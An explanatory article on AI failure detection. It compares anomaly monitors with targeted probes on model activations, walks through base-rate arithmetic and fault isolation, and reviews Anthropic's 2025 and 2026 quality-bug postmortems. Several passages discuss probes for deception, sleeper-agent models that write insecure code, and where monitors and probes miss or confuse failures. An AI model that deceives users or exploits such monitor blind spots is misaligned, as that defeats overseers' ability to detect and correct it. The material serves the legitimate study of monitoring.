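# Broad anomaly monitoring and targeted probes for identifying AI failures

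## What is an anomaly monitor, and what is a targeted probe?

Anomaly monitors and targeted probes both automatically detect failures in AI systems. An anomaly monitor learns what is normal for a system and scores how far each new case departs from it, without needing a description of the failure. A targeted probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on the numbers a model computes internally to detect one specific state or behaviour, such as deception or a request for help with a cyberattack.

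Developers want such detectors because they cannot always tell from a model's output that something has gone wrong. For example, a security hole in generated code can look like ordinary code. A second language model could read every conversation, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that this could double the cost of running the service if the second model is about as capable as the first. A probe costs far less because it works on numbers that the first model has already computed.

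### Activations, layers and the trusted set

A neural network processes an input in a series of layers. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer then computes new lists from the previous layer's lists. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. The activations for one token at one layer form a vector, often with thousands of entries, which a detector can treat as a point in a high-dimensional space.

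The choice of layer matters. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained a separate linear classifier on the activations of each layer they studied in several image-recognition networks, without letting the classifiers influence the networks. In ResNet-50, the classifier's error fell from 99% on the raw input to 31% near the output. Later layers hold no more information about the picture than the input does, but they arrange it so that a simple classifier can use it. Kramár and colleagues read a layer from the middle of the model. *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks* (2023) reports that anomaly scores on image networks commonly use the last hidden layer, though some methods combine scores from several layers.

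A prompt produces one vector per token, so the builder must also decide how to combine the vectors into one score. Some probes read only the final token, and others average over all of them. Averaging works less well when the relevant passage is short and the prompt is long. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, a linear probe that averaged over tokens missed 14% of cyberattack requests in short prompts and 99% of those in very long ones.

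An anomaly monitor also needs a trusted set of examples that its builders believe to be normal, which limits the set to cases people can check. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) built their trusted set from the easiest quarter of their questions and tested their monitors on the hardest quarter. This imitates a real situation in which people can verify a capable model's simple work and want to be warned about problems in the rest. It also means that a hard question may look unusual merely because it is hard.

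### Building the anomaly monitor

In *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) define an anomaly as an observation that lies far from some concept of normality. The practical reason they give for starting from normal cases is that labelled failures often do not exist, and those that do seldom cover every way things can go wrong.

One simple monitor of this type works as follows. The builder runs the trusted set through the model and stores the activations at a chosen layer. From these the builder computes the mean m, which is the centre of the normal cases, and the covariance matrix S, which records how widely each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. Each new case x then gets a score, its Mahalanobis distance from the centre:

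d(x) = sqrt((x − m)^T S^-1 (x − m))

Subtracting m gives the case's position relative to the centre of the normal data. Multiplying by the inverse of S accounts for how much normal cases vary in each direction, so a step of a given length adds more to the distance in directions where they vary less. With a single coordinate, the formula gives the number of standard deviations between the case and the mean.

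The monitor raises an alarm when d exceeds a threshold, a cut-off score chosen by the builder. No single value works for every layer, because normal distances grow with the number of dimensions. If normal data follow a bell curve in k dimensions, the average squared distance of a normal case is k, so in a layer with 4,096 coordinates an ordinary case lies about 64 from the mean. Builders therefore do better to set the threshold from the scores of trusted cases they did not use to calculate m and S. If the trusted set has fewer examples than coordinates, S has no inverse. One remedy, which Johnston and colleagues also tried, is to measure distance only along the directions in which the trusted data vary most.

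The method is popular largely because it doesn't require retraining the model. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) reports that it is highly effective on inputs very different from the normal data but often fails on anomalous inputs that resemble the normal data. A failure that barely changes the activations gets a low score, even if its consequences are serious.

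### Building the targeted probe

A probe begins with a named target and a set of labelled examples: 1 where the target is present, 0 where it is absent. The builder runs the examples through the model, stores the activations and fits a classifier to them. The usual choice is logistic regression:

p = sigmoid(w·x + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

The term w·x multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, so the vector w picks out one direction in the space of activations. The number b shifts the total up or down, and the sigmoid maps it to a value between 0 and 1. Fitting means finding the w and b that give the lowest total penalty over the labelled examples. The penalty is −ln(p) for an example labelled 1 and −ln(1 − p) for an example labelled 0, so a confident wrong answer gets a very large penalty.

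A cruder way to find a direction is to subtract the average activation of the examples labelled 0 from that of the examples labelled 1. As *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains, this uses only these two averages, whereas logistic regression chooses its direction by how well it classifies all the training activations.

What a probe detects depends on where its labels come from. Cybersecurity experts labelled the short attack prompts that Kramár and colleagues used. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) used labels from WildGuardMix, a public dataset with about 87,000 training prompts marked harmful or harmless. States such as deception are harder to label because the text alone doesn't show them, so researchers train probes on stand-ins such as yes-or-no answers to questions about dangerous behaviour.

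### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a shop runs a customer-service model and a monitor reads only two of its activations. On ordinary conversations, both activations average 0, so m = (0, 0). They are uncorrelated, with variances of 4 and 0.25, so their standard deviations are 2 and 0.5.

The shop then starts to sell insurance, and customers ask about it. The new topic is harmless, and it moves the activations to (6, 0). In some other conversations the model invents a refund policy that the shop does not have, and this failure moves the activations to (0, 1.5). The distances are:

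- insurance questions: d = sqrt(6² / 4) = sqrt(9) = 3
- invented refunds: d = sqrt(1.5² / 0.25) = sqrt(9) = 3

The insurance questions moved the activations four times as far as the invented refunds did. But the first coordinate normally varies four times as much as the second, so the two cases are equally unusual after rescaling. Any threshold on d that flags the invented refunds will also flag the insurance questions.

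A probe can separate invented refunds from insurance questions. Suppose the shop's engineers label many conversations with invented refunds and equally many ordinary ones, and each group scatters around its centre in the same way. Logistic regression then gives about w = (0, 6) and b = −4.5. The first weight is zero because the first coordinate doesn't help distinguish the two groups. The probe gives invented refunds p = 0.99 and insurance questions p = 0.01, the same as an ordinary conversation.

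Now suppose a software fault makes the model produce garbled text and moves the activations to (6, 0). The anomaly monitor gives this failure a distance of 3, well away from ordinary conversations. The probe gives it p = 0.01, which is consistent with its training, because the engineers didn't train it to detect garbled text. Insurance questions land on the same point, so no detector that reads only these two numbers can tell them apart from garbled text. The engineers would have to read another layer or the conversations themselves.

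### Thresholds, false alarms and AUROC

The false-positive rate is the share of cases without the target failure that a monitor flags, and it depends on the threshold. If the activations in the example follow a bell curve, the probe at a threshold of p = 0.5 catches about 93% of invented refunds and flags 6.7% of ordinary conversations. Raising the threshold to 0.82 cuts the false-positive rate to 2.3%, but also lowers the share of failures caught to 84%. Even the lower false-positive rate can be a burden when failures are rare. If ten of 10,000 conversations contain an invented refund, the stricter threshold catches about eight of them and also flags about 227 ordinary conversations.

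Striking this balance requires judging how bad each kind of error is. When Kramár and colleagues chose a threshold for their cyberattack probes, they counted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt as ten times as bad as a missed attack, because attacks are very rare in real traffic. They were more tolerant of false alarms on hard negatives, which are harmless cases chosen because they resemble the failure, such as a request to explain how attackers carried out the 2017 breach at the credit bureau Equifax. The probe they selected for further study flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 6.7% of short hard negatives, so a false-positive rate is hard to interpret without knowing which harmless cases it was measured on.

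Researchers often want a measure that does not depend on one threshold, and the usual choice is AUROC (some papers write AUC). It is the probability that a detector scores a random failure above a random non-failure. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It too changes with the comparison, as the customer-service example shows if every group of cases has the same bell-shaped spread around its own centre:

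| Comparison | AUROC of the anomaly monitor | AUROC of the refund probe |
|---|---|---|
| Invented refunds against ordinary conversations | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Invented refunds against insurance questions | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Garbled text against ordinary conversations | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Garbled text against insurance questions | 0.50 | 0.50 |

An engineer who tested the monitor only on ordinary conversations would correctly report 0.95, but that figure would not predict how well the monitor worked in the week the insurance questions arrived. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, guarded against a similar problem in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), where they tested a probe on a model that writes insecure code under certain conditions. They calculated false-positive rates separately for coding questions and general questions, and reported the worse result.

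### Ground truth, planted failures and confounders

Calculating any of these figures requires knowing which cases are failures. This knowledge of what really happened, obtained independently of the monitor being tested, is called the ground truth. An engineer can easily establish it for an invented refund by looking up the shop's policy, but may have no way to establish it for a model's hidden intention.

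Researchers often get round this by planting a failure, which means deliberately training or building a known fault into a model. Johnston and colleagues trained models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when the name was Bob, so they knew from the name which behaviour to expect. On several of their datasets, however, the models never learned to treat the two names differently, so researchers need to check that the planted fault is actually present.

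The names also illustrate a confounder, which is something other than the target cause that changes a monitor's score. In the original data, every normal prompt used the name Alice and every faulty one used Bob, so a detector could do well by reacting only to the name. Johnston and colleagues replaced the two names with sixteen of each kind and used different names in the trusted set and the test set. In a comparison on one of their models, detection got worse or did not improve on every task except one, which supports their suspicion that the earlier scores depended partly on the names.

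### Detection and diagnosis

Detection establishes that something is wrong, and diagnosis establishes what it is. A high Mahalanobis distance does neither, because it shows only that a case is unusual. In an example from Ruff and colleagues, a monitor has learned what cats look like. A dog, a cat of a rare breed and a cat of a new breed may all score as anomalies, and the methods for finding them are essentially the same.

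An engineer can learn a little more from the monitor by checking which coordinates contributed to the distance. In the customer-service example, the whole squared distance of 9 comes from the first coordinate for insurance questions and from the second for invented refunds, so this check distinguishes the two alarms. But the monitor doesn't show what each coordinate represents. To learn that movement along the second one means an invented refund, somebody has to examine such cases and label them, which gives them most of what they need to train a probe.

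A probe's alarm means that the activations resemble those of the examples labelled 1 more than those of the examples labelled 0. The name attached to the alarm may therefore be the wrong diagnosis. For example, if most of the labelled refund conversations had involved angry customers, the probe might respond in part to anger.

A symptom is what a monitor or a user observes, such as an unusual activation pattern or a wrong answer. The cause is the fault or mechanism that produced it. For example, in spring 2026 users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, found it forgetful and repetitive. According to Anthropic's engineering account, the cause of these symptoms was a bug that repeated a step on every turn of a session when it should have happened only once.

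Complaints of this kind also count as an anomaly monitor, although they come from outside the network. The number of complaints has a normal level, as does a model's score on a fixed set of test questions (an evaluation, or eval). A jump in complaints or a fall in the score is an anomaly even if nobody described it in advance. Often no single complaint is remarkable and only the run of them is, which Ruff and colleagues would class as a group anomaly, so the signal is slow. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how three infrastructure bugs led users to report worse answers from Claude in August 2025. The first reports were hard to tell from the usual variation in feedback, and the frequency and persistence of the reports did not stand out until late in the month.

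The Claude Code complaints of 2026 also had three causes, all changes to the product. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes symptoms that varied widely depending on when people used the tool and which features they relied on. Together they looked like one broad, inconsistent decline, and at first neither Anthropic's own use of the product nor its evals reproduced the problems.

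## Why does an alarm seldom reveal its cause?

Several causes can set off the same alarm. The probability that a particular cause was responsible depends partly on how strongly it affects the monitor and partly on how often it occurs. If deception is rare, a monitor can therefore flag nearly every deceptive conversation even though very few of its alarms are due to deception.

### Bayes' rule with several causes

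Suppose an anomaly monitor reads 10,000 conversations with a chatbot. In 300 of them, the user raises a harmless topic that the trusted set does not cover. Another 50 are affected by a serving fault, an error in the software or hardware that runs the model. The model deceives the user in 10, and the remaining 9,640 are ordinary. These figures and the alarm probabilities in the table are hypothetical.

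| Cause | Conversations | Probability of an alarm | Expected alarms | Share of all alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar harmless topic | 300 | 0.5 | 150 | 51% |
| None (ordinary conversation) | 9,640 | 0.01 | 96.4 | 33% |
| Serving fault | 50 | 0.8 | 40 | 14% |
| Deception | 10 | 0.9 | 9 | 3% |

Multiplying the number of conversations by the probability of an alarm gives the expected alarms, which add up to about 295. Each cause's share is its own alarms divided by that total. Bayes' rule expresses the same calculation in probabilities:

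P(cause | alarm) = P(cause) × P(alarm | cause) / [sum over all causes of P(cause) × P(alarm | cause)]

The vertical bar means "given", so P(alarm | cause) is the probability of an alarm when that cause is present. P(cause) is the base rate, or how common the cause is overall. For deception, the numerator is 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009 and the sum is 0.02954, so about 3% of alarms come from deception.

The monitor is 90 times as likely to flag a deceptive conversation as an ordinary one. But ordinary conversations outnumber deceptive ones 964 to 1, so they produce more than ten times as many alarms. An engineer who checked a random alarm would most likely find a user asking about something new.

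Each cause's share of the alarms can also change while the monitor stays the same. If a bad software update spread the serving fault to 1,600 conversations instead of 50, and the number of ordinary conversations fell to match, the monitor would raise about 1,520 alarms. Serving faults would account for 84% of them and deception for 0.6%. An engineer who had learned from experience that most alarms meant a new topic would now be wrong about most of them.

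Security researchers faced this problem long before language models. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer installation that logs a million records and suffers two intrusions a day. Each intrusion leaves traces in ten records, so 2 in every 100,000 records belong to an intrusion. If a detector flags all of these records and only 1 in 100,000 of the others, just 66% of its alarms are genuine. If it flags 1 in 1,000 of the others, about 2% are genuine.

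Missing some intrusions has much less effect on the share of alarms that are genuine. With the stricter false-alarm rate, cutting the detection rate from 100% to 70% lowers that share only from 66% to 58%. Axelsson therefore concluded that false alarms are the limiting factor for such a system. He also cited research on power station and factory operators suggesting that most would have lost faith in an alarm system by the time half its alarms were false.

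The published anomaly detectors he compared with his target had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high. Some detectors designed around known attacks came close to the target, but their detection rates fell sharply on unfamiliar attacks. The arithmetic applies to any detector of rare events, but the anomaly results came from a single 1993 study, so they are weak evidence about anomaly detection in general and no evidence about language models.

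### Adding a second detector

Suppose the engineers run a deception probe on the 295 alarms. The probe catches 80% of deceptive conversations (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 2% of the others (its false-positive rate). On average, it would flag 7.2 of the 9 deceptive conversations and 5.7 of the 286 others, so about 56% of the conversations flagged by both detectors would be deceptive. If the engineers ran the probe alone on all 10,000 conversations, it would flag about 208, of which 8, or 4%, would be deceptive, only slightly better than the anomaly monitor's 3%.

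The combination works because the probe is much more likely to flag deception than the other causes of an alarm. Before any alarm, there is one deceptive conversation for every 30 on unfamiliar topics. The anomaly monitor is only 1.8 times as likely to flag a deceptive conversation as one on an unfamiliar topic (0.9 against 0.5), so its alarms still include only one deceptive conversation for every 17 on unfamiliar topics. The probe is 40 times as likely to flag a deceptive conversation (0.8 against 0.02), so among conversations flagged by both, deceptive ones outnumber those on unfamiliar topics by 2.4 to 1.

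But suppose unfamiliar topics also confuse the probe, so that it flags 20% of harmless conversations on those topics and still 2% of other harmless conversations. Both detectors then flag 30 harmless conversations on unfamiliar topics, and the deceptive share of conversations flagged by both drops from 56% to about 18%. An engineer could easily overlook this confounder because unfamiliar topics make up only 3% of traffic, so the probe's overall false-positive rate rises only from 2.0% to 2.5%. However, they make up half of the anomaly monitor's alarms, which are the cases the probe has to sort.

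Both the 56% and the 18% rest on an assumption, which is that the two detectors err independently given the cause. Among ordinary conversations, for example, the ones that the monitor flags must be no more likely than the rest to trip the probe. Only then can an engineer multiply the two rates:

P(both flag | cause) = P(monitor flags | cause) × P(probe flags | cause)

Independence is doubtful when both detectors read the same activations, because an odd phrase might disturb both. Of the 9,640 ordinary conversations, the probe flags about 193 and the monitor flags about 96. If their errors are independent, both detectors flag about two of the same conversations. If they both flagged 29, the share of deceptive conversations among the joint alarms would again be only 18%, even though each detector's own error rates were unchanged. Engineers can check the assumption by running both detectors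 on harmless conversations of each kind and counting the joint alarms.

### Fault isolation

Control engineers face the same problem with engines and chemical plants, and they call working out which fault is present "fault isolation." In computer science, *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) defines a diagnosis as a minimal set of components whose failure would reconcile the observations with how the system should work. Under this definition, one observation can have several diagnoses.

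One of his examples is a circuit with three multipliers and two adders. Each multiplier receives a 3 and a 2 and should therefore output 6. Adder 1 adds the outputs of multipliers 1 and 2, and adder 2 adds those of multipliers 2 and 3, so both adders should output 12. In fact adder 1 outputs 10 and adder 2 outputs 12. There are four diagnoses:

- multiplier 1 is faulty
- adder 1 is faulty
- multipliers 2 and 3 are both faulty, and their errors cancel out in adder 2
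- multiplier 2 and adder 2 are both faulty, and again the errors cancel out

An engineer can narrow the list by measuring a value that differs between the diagnoses. Multiplier 2 must output 6 if only multiplier 1 or only adder 1 has failed, and 4 under the other two diagnoses. If it outputs 5, all four diagnoses are wrong, and Reiter derives four new ones, each with three faulty components. Ruling out every suspected cause on a list may therefore mean that several things have failed at once.

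Control engineers run several tests side by side and design each to respond to some faults but not others. A typical test compares a measurement with the value predicted by a mathematical model of the plant, and raises an alarm if the gap is too large. The pattern of alarms across all the tests is the fault's signature. Here is a signature table for the chatbot, where 1 means that a test responds and 0 means that it doesn't. In the one new test, engineers rerun the prompt on a server known to work and compare the answers.

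| Cause | Anomaly monitor | Deception probe | Rerun on a working server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar topic | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Deception | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Corrupted output | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Request sent to the wrong server | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The anomaly monitor responds to every cause in the table, so it can detect a failure but can't help identify the cause. The other two tests separate unfamiliar topics, deception and server trouble. Corrupted output and misrouted requests produce the same results on all three tests, so making the tests more accurate would not distinguish them. The engineers need another test that responds to only one of the two, such as a check of the server's log. In general, n yes-or-no tests have 2^n possible patterns of results, including the one in which no test responds. Three tests can therefore distinguish at most seven causes, and only if each cause has its own pattern.

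The deception probe in the example also misses 20% of deceptive conversations, so the pattern for an unfamiliar topic (1, 0, 0) also fits a deception that the probe missed. When a test can miss a fault in this way, control engineers often mark the entry X, for "may respond". An alarm from the test then rules out the causes marked 0, but the lack of an alarm does not rule out the causes marked X. Faults can also occur together. Deception on a misrouted request would probably set off all three tests. No single cause in the table has that pattern, and in a longer table it might match the wrong cause.

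An engineer who assumes more about how faults behave can isolate more of them. Suppose two pumps feed a tank and the engineer can measure only the total flow. In three successive hours, pump 1 should deliver 10, 20 and 10 litres and pump 2 should deliver 10, 10 and 20, but the totals fall short by 5, 10 and 5. If a faulty pump delivers a constant fraction of its proper flow, pump 1 must be faulty and delivering half of what it should. But if a faulty pump can deliver any amount in any hour, a fault in pump 2 would explain the shortfall equally well, with deliveries of 5, 0 and 15 litres.

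Choosing between an anomaly monitor and a targeted probe involves a similar tradeoff. The monitor is built on almost no assumptions about the failure, so it can do little to narrow down the cause. The probe's diagnosis is only as reliable as its builders' assumption that nothing else produces the same pattern.

### Three infrastructure bugs in 2025

In the circuit and chatbot examples, someone has already listed the possible faults. Anthropic's engineers had no such list when they investigated the August 2025 complaints, and the effects of the three bugs overlapped.

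On 5 August, a routing error began sending some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for an upcoming feature, a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of a million tokens. According to Anthropic, the error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, and unintentionally sent more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

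Reports were contradictory because the damage was uneven. Routing was "sticky", so a user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to have the next one sent there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one misrouted message, while others saw nothing wrong.

A hypothetical calculation shows why the early complaints were hard to notice. Suppose users complain about 1 in 200 ordinary answers and 1 in 20 misrouted ones. With no routing error, 10,000 requests lead to 50 complaints. If the error affects 0.8% of requests, the total rises to about 54, an increase that could easily be chance. If it affects 16%, the total rises to 122, and 80 of those complaints concern misrouted requests.

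By the time the routing error peaked, two more bugs were active. On 25 August Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The configuration occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. Some users who asked a question in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and some received code with obvious syntax errors.

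The remaining bug had a history going back to December 2024. A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token and then choosing among the likely ones. That month, engineers noticed that on TPUs the most probable token was sometimes missing from the choice, and they added a workaround. They later traced the problem to a mismatch in numerical precision. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so the most probable token could differ between steps. In late August 2025 they fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround.

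The workaround had also been hiding a different fault, in an operation that finds the most probable tokens quickly but approximately. A bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made this operation return completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes. The outcome also depended on which operations ran before or after it and whether engineers had turned on their debugging tools, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

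Anthropic gives enough detail to build a signature table for the three bugs:

| Bug | Models | Platforms | Dates in 2025 | Symptom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's own service; Amazon Bedrock (at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests); Google's Vertex AI (under 0.0004%) | From 5 August; fix rolled out 4–18 September | Worse answers, often through a whole session |
| Output corruption | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's own service | 25–28 August (both Opus models); 25 August–2 September (Sonnet 4) | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers; syntax errors |
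| Compiler bug | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's own service | From 25 or 26 August (the account gives both dates); rolled back 4 September (Haiku 3.5) and 12 September (Opus 3) | Most probable token dropped; same prompt works once and then fails |

Some complaints would have been easy to trace to a cause. Of the three bugs, only the compiler bug affected Haiku 3.5, and only the routing error affected Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service through which other companies use Claude. A Thai word in an English answer pointed to the third bug, output corruption. On Vertex AI, Google's equivalent of Bedrock, the routing error affected fewer than 1 request in 250,000, so a poor answer there was much more likely to be ordinary variation.

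But any of the three bugs could have caused a vaguely worse answer from Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's own service on 30 August. Even afterwards, Anthropic could not determine the cause of every such case. Its engineers could not reproduce the compiler bug on Sonnet 4 and rolled back the change there as a precaution. For Opus 3, they relied on user reports consistent with the bug.

Diagnosis was also harder than the table suggests, because nobody could have filled it in before the bugs were found. In August the engineers kept receiving complaints but had no clear way to connect them with recent changes. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the engineers did not immediately suspect that day's load-balancing change, because such changes were routine. Privacy controls also limited their access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often could not examine the faulty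 answers.

### Why the evaluations missed the bugs

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and trial releases to small groups. These checks did not capture what users were reporting. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a task can still end in the right answer. It also says it relied too much on noisy evaluations.

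If a model answers 80% of 1,000 test questions correctly, chance alone moves its score by about 1.3 percentage points from one set of questions to the next. Even if every misrouted request led to a wrong answer, a fault in 0.8% of requests would lower the score by only about 0.6 points, less than the variation from chance. At the 16% peak, the drop would be almost 13 points and obvious, but only if the test questions went through the same routing system as users' requests.

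Anthropic's remedies address these weaknesses. Its engineers added a deployment test that targets the corruption bug by looking for unexpected characters in the output. They also developed more sensitive evaluations to distinguish working implementations from broken ones. The company promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users, where a routing error would show up, and to build better tools for investigating feedback.

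InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes an outside engineer, Mike Hearn, who thought the plan to rely more heavily on evaluations was the wrong emphasis. He was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, small automatic checks that each verify one piece of code, and noted that the published test for the compiler bug only printed its results. His criticism has force because a failed unit test identifies the piece of code at fault, whereas a lower evaluation score could have many causes. But a unit test might well have missed the compiler bug, which depended on batch size and the surrounding operations, and somebody would have had to think of writing the test.

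### Three product changes in 2026

In spring 2026, the problem was in a product built around the model. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company could immediately confirm that the API, through which developers use Claude directly, and the systems that run the model were unaffected. The search was therefore limited to Claude Code and two related products.

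One of the three changes deliberately traded some capability for speed. On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks, from high to medium, because long thinking sometimes made the program seem frozen. In internal tests, medium effort was slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks. Users said Claude Code felt less intelligent, though most kept the new default. Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April. The engineers did not have to search for this cause, but they had misjudged how much users would mind.

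The caching bug was much harder to find. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation history so that the model can refer to its reasons for previous edits. To save time and money, the system also caches the conversation, storing the processed text for reuse. The cache drops this text after a period of inactivity, so a user who returns later has to wait while the system processes the whole conversation again.

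On 26 March Anthropic released a change to make this cheaper. When a user returned to a session that had been idle for more than an hour, the program was supposed to delete old reasoning once. Because of a bug, it instead deleted all but the latest block of reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, the model lost even its reasoning from the current turn. It kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, which explains the forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools.

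The same bug probably produced a symptom that looked unrelated. Each deletion changed the conversation, so it no longer matched the stored text and the system had to process it again. Anthropic believes this is why some users reported reaching their usage limits sooner than expected. An investigator who sorted complaints by symptom would have grouped these reports separately from the bug's other effects.

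Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. One concerned message queuing and ran only on Anthropic's internal systems. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning and inadvertently suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the version that customers used. Anthropic's own use of the product therefore seldom exposed the bug, and not seeing it there was little evidence that it was absent. The change that caused the bug had also passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

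The last of the three changes was to the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude Code gives the model before the user's first message. Anthropic added an instruction on 16 April, alongside the new model Opus 4.7, to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. It had tested the instruction internally for several weeks and found no loss of quality.

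During the investigation, the engineers ran an ablation, in which they removed individual lines from the system prompt to measure what each one contributed, using a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which the engineers attributed to the length limits. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

An ablation is better evidence about a cause than a coincidence of dates because engineers change only one suspected cause. The 3% figure is still uncertain. Anthropic does not give the number of evaluations or a margin of error, and if engineers test many lines on many evaluations, some scores will fall by chance. With 1,000 questions and a model that gets 80% right, the difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points from chance alone. Chance is a less likely explanation because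 the drop appeared in two models. Anthropic also says that the instruction did harm in combination with other changes to the prompt, so it might be harmless in a different prompt.

### Evidence from outside the company

Both accounts come from Anthropic, which had an interest in how the story came out, and outsiders can check only parts of them. Fortune (2026) reported that several heavy users had cancelled their subscriptions and that some felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response to their complaints. Some suspected that the company was saving money at their expense. In its 2025 account, Anthropic denied ever reducing quality because of demand or server load. In 2026, a commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that the real reason for deleting old reasoning was cost rather than speed. A different motive would not change how the bug worked, but nobody outside the company has the records to rule out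 further causes.

The most detailed outside evidence came from Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip maker AMD. According to InfoQ, she analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the model had shifted from reading code first towards editing it immediately, and that its reasoning had become shallower. These findings fit well with lower reasoning effort and lost reasoning, and her analysis did not depend on Anthropic's goodwill.

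But measuring a symptom carefully does not identify its cause. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, replied to the analysis that a setting from February only hid the model's reasoning from the screen without affecting it. If so, a drop in visible reasoning does not by itself show that the model reasoned less. The dates do not quite match either. TechRadar's *'Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks'* reports that Laurenzo traced the decline to around February, but the earliest of Anthropic's three changes came on 4 March, so either her dating was imprecise or something else was also wrong.

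Users proposed other causes. InfoQ reports complaints that Claude Code passes some tasks to the cheaper Haiku model more often than users expect, which Anthropic's account does not address. One user found that the length limits were still in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had withdrawn them, and wrote a script to counteract them. The script countered five bad habits at once, and the resulting improvement could have come from countering any of them, so it does not confirm that the limits had done harm, although InfoQ says it does.

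Anthropic's timeline allows a better check. The company had restored the higher reasoning effort by 7 April, fixed the caching bug on 10 April, and introduced the length limits on 16 April. For users with an up-to-date version, none of the three changes was active between 10 and 16 April. If the diagnosis is complete, these users' complaints about new sessions should have fallen to the normal level in that period and then risen again. Anthropic has the feedback to test this, but its account doesn't include daily complaint counts.

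## When can an anomaly score find a failure nobody described?

When complaints about Claude rose in August 2025, Anthropic's engineers could not have trained a probe for the three bugs, because they did not yet know what the bugs were. An anomaly score doesn't require that knowledge, so it can in principle catch a failure the first time it happens. But it will do so only if the failure changes the score more than harmless novelty does.

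### The diamond in the vault

In 2022 Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed looking for unusual processing inside the model instead of unusual inputs. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which describes his joint work with Mark Xu, uses the example of a diamond in a vault, several cameras, and a model that accurately predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of extracting information that a model has but does not report.) The owner wants to know whether the diamond will stay in the vault, but the model predicts only camera images. A thief who tampers with the cameras or leaves a fake diamond can produce the same images as an untouched diamond.

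Christiano's method starts with cases in which the diamond appeared on camera and really was there. The next step is to use the model's weights and inputs to explain why it predicts those images. The explanation might be that the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms, so each frame looks like the one before. When the model predicts that the diamond will appear in a new case, the owner checks whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction. If it doesn't, the case is an anomaly, even if the images look normal.

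Suppose a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The images stay the same because the thief copied the diamond's appearance, so the usual explanation fails. It would fail even for an atom-for-atom copy. Normally the atoms stay in place because only small disturbances act on them, but here a very large disturbance happened to end in the same arrangement.

Christiano used the term "mechanistic anomaly detection" for detecting when an output is produced for an abnormal reason, even if the input looks ordinary. In his example, a camera is pointed at a diamond in a vault. A new carpet in the vault makes the input unusual, but the diamond still appears on camera for the normal reason. If the diamond is stolen from a familiar vault, the camera may still produce ordinary images, but for an abnormal reason. A monitor that compares inputs would flag the carpet and miss the theft.

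One of his examples for language models is a story in which a character answers a factual question incorrectly. The model may not have learned the answer, or it may have learned it but predict that the character would be ignorant or would lie. The text is the same in both cases. A mechanistic anomaly detector would learn from many cases of the first kind and then flag a case of the second, even if nobody had described the second kind.

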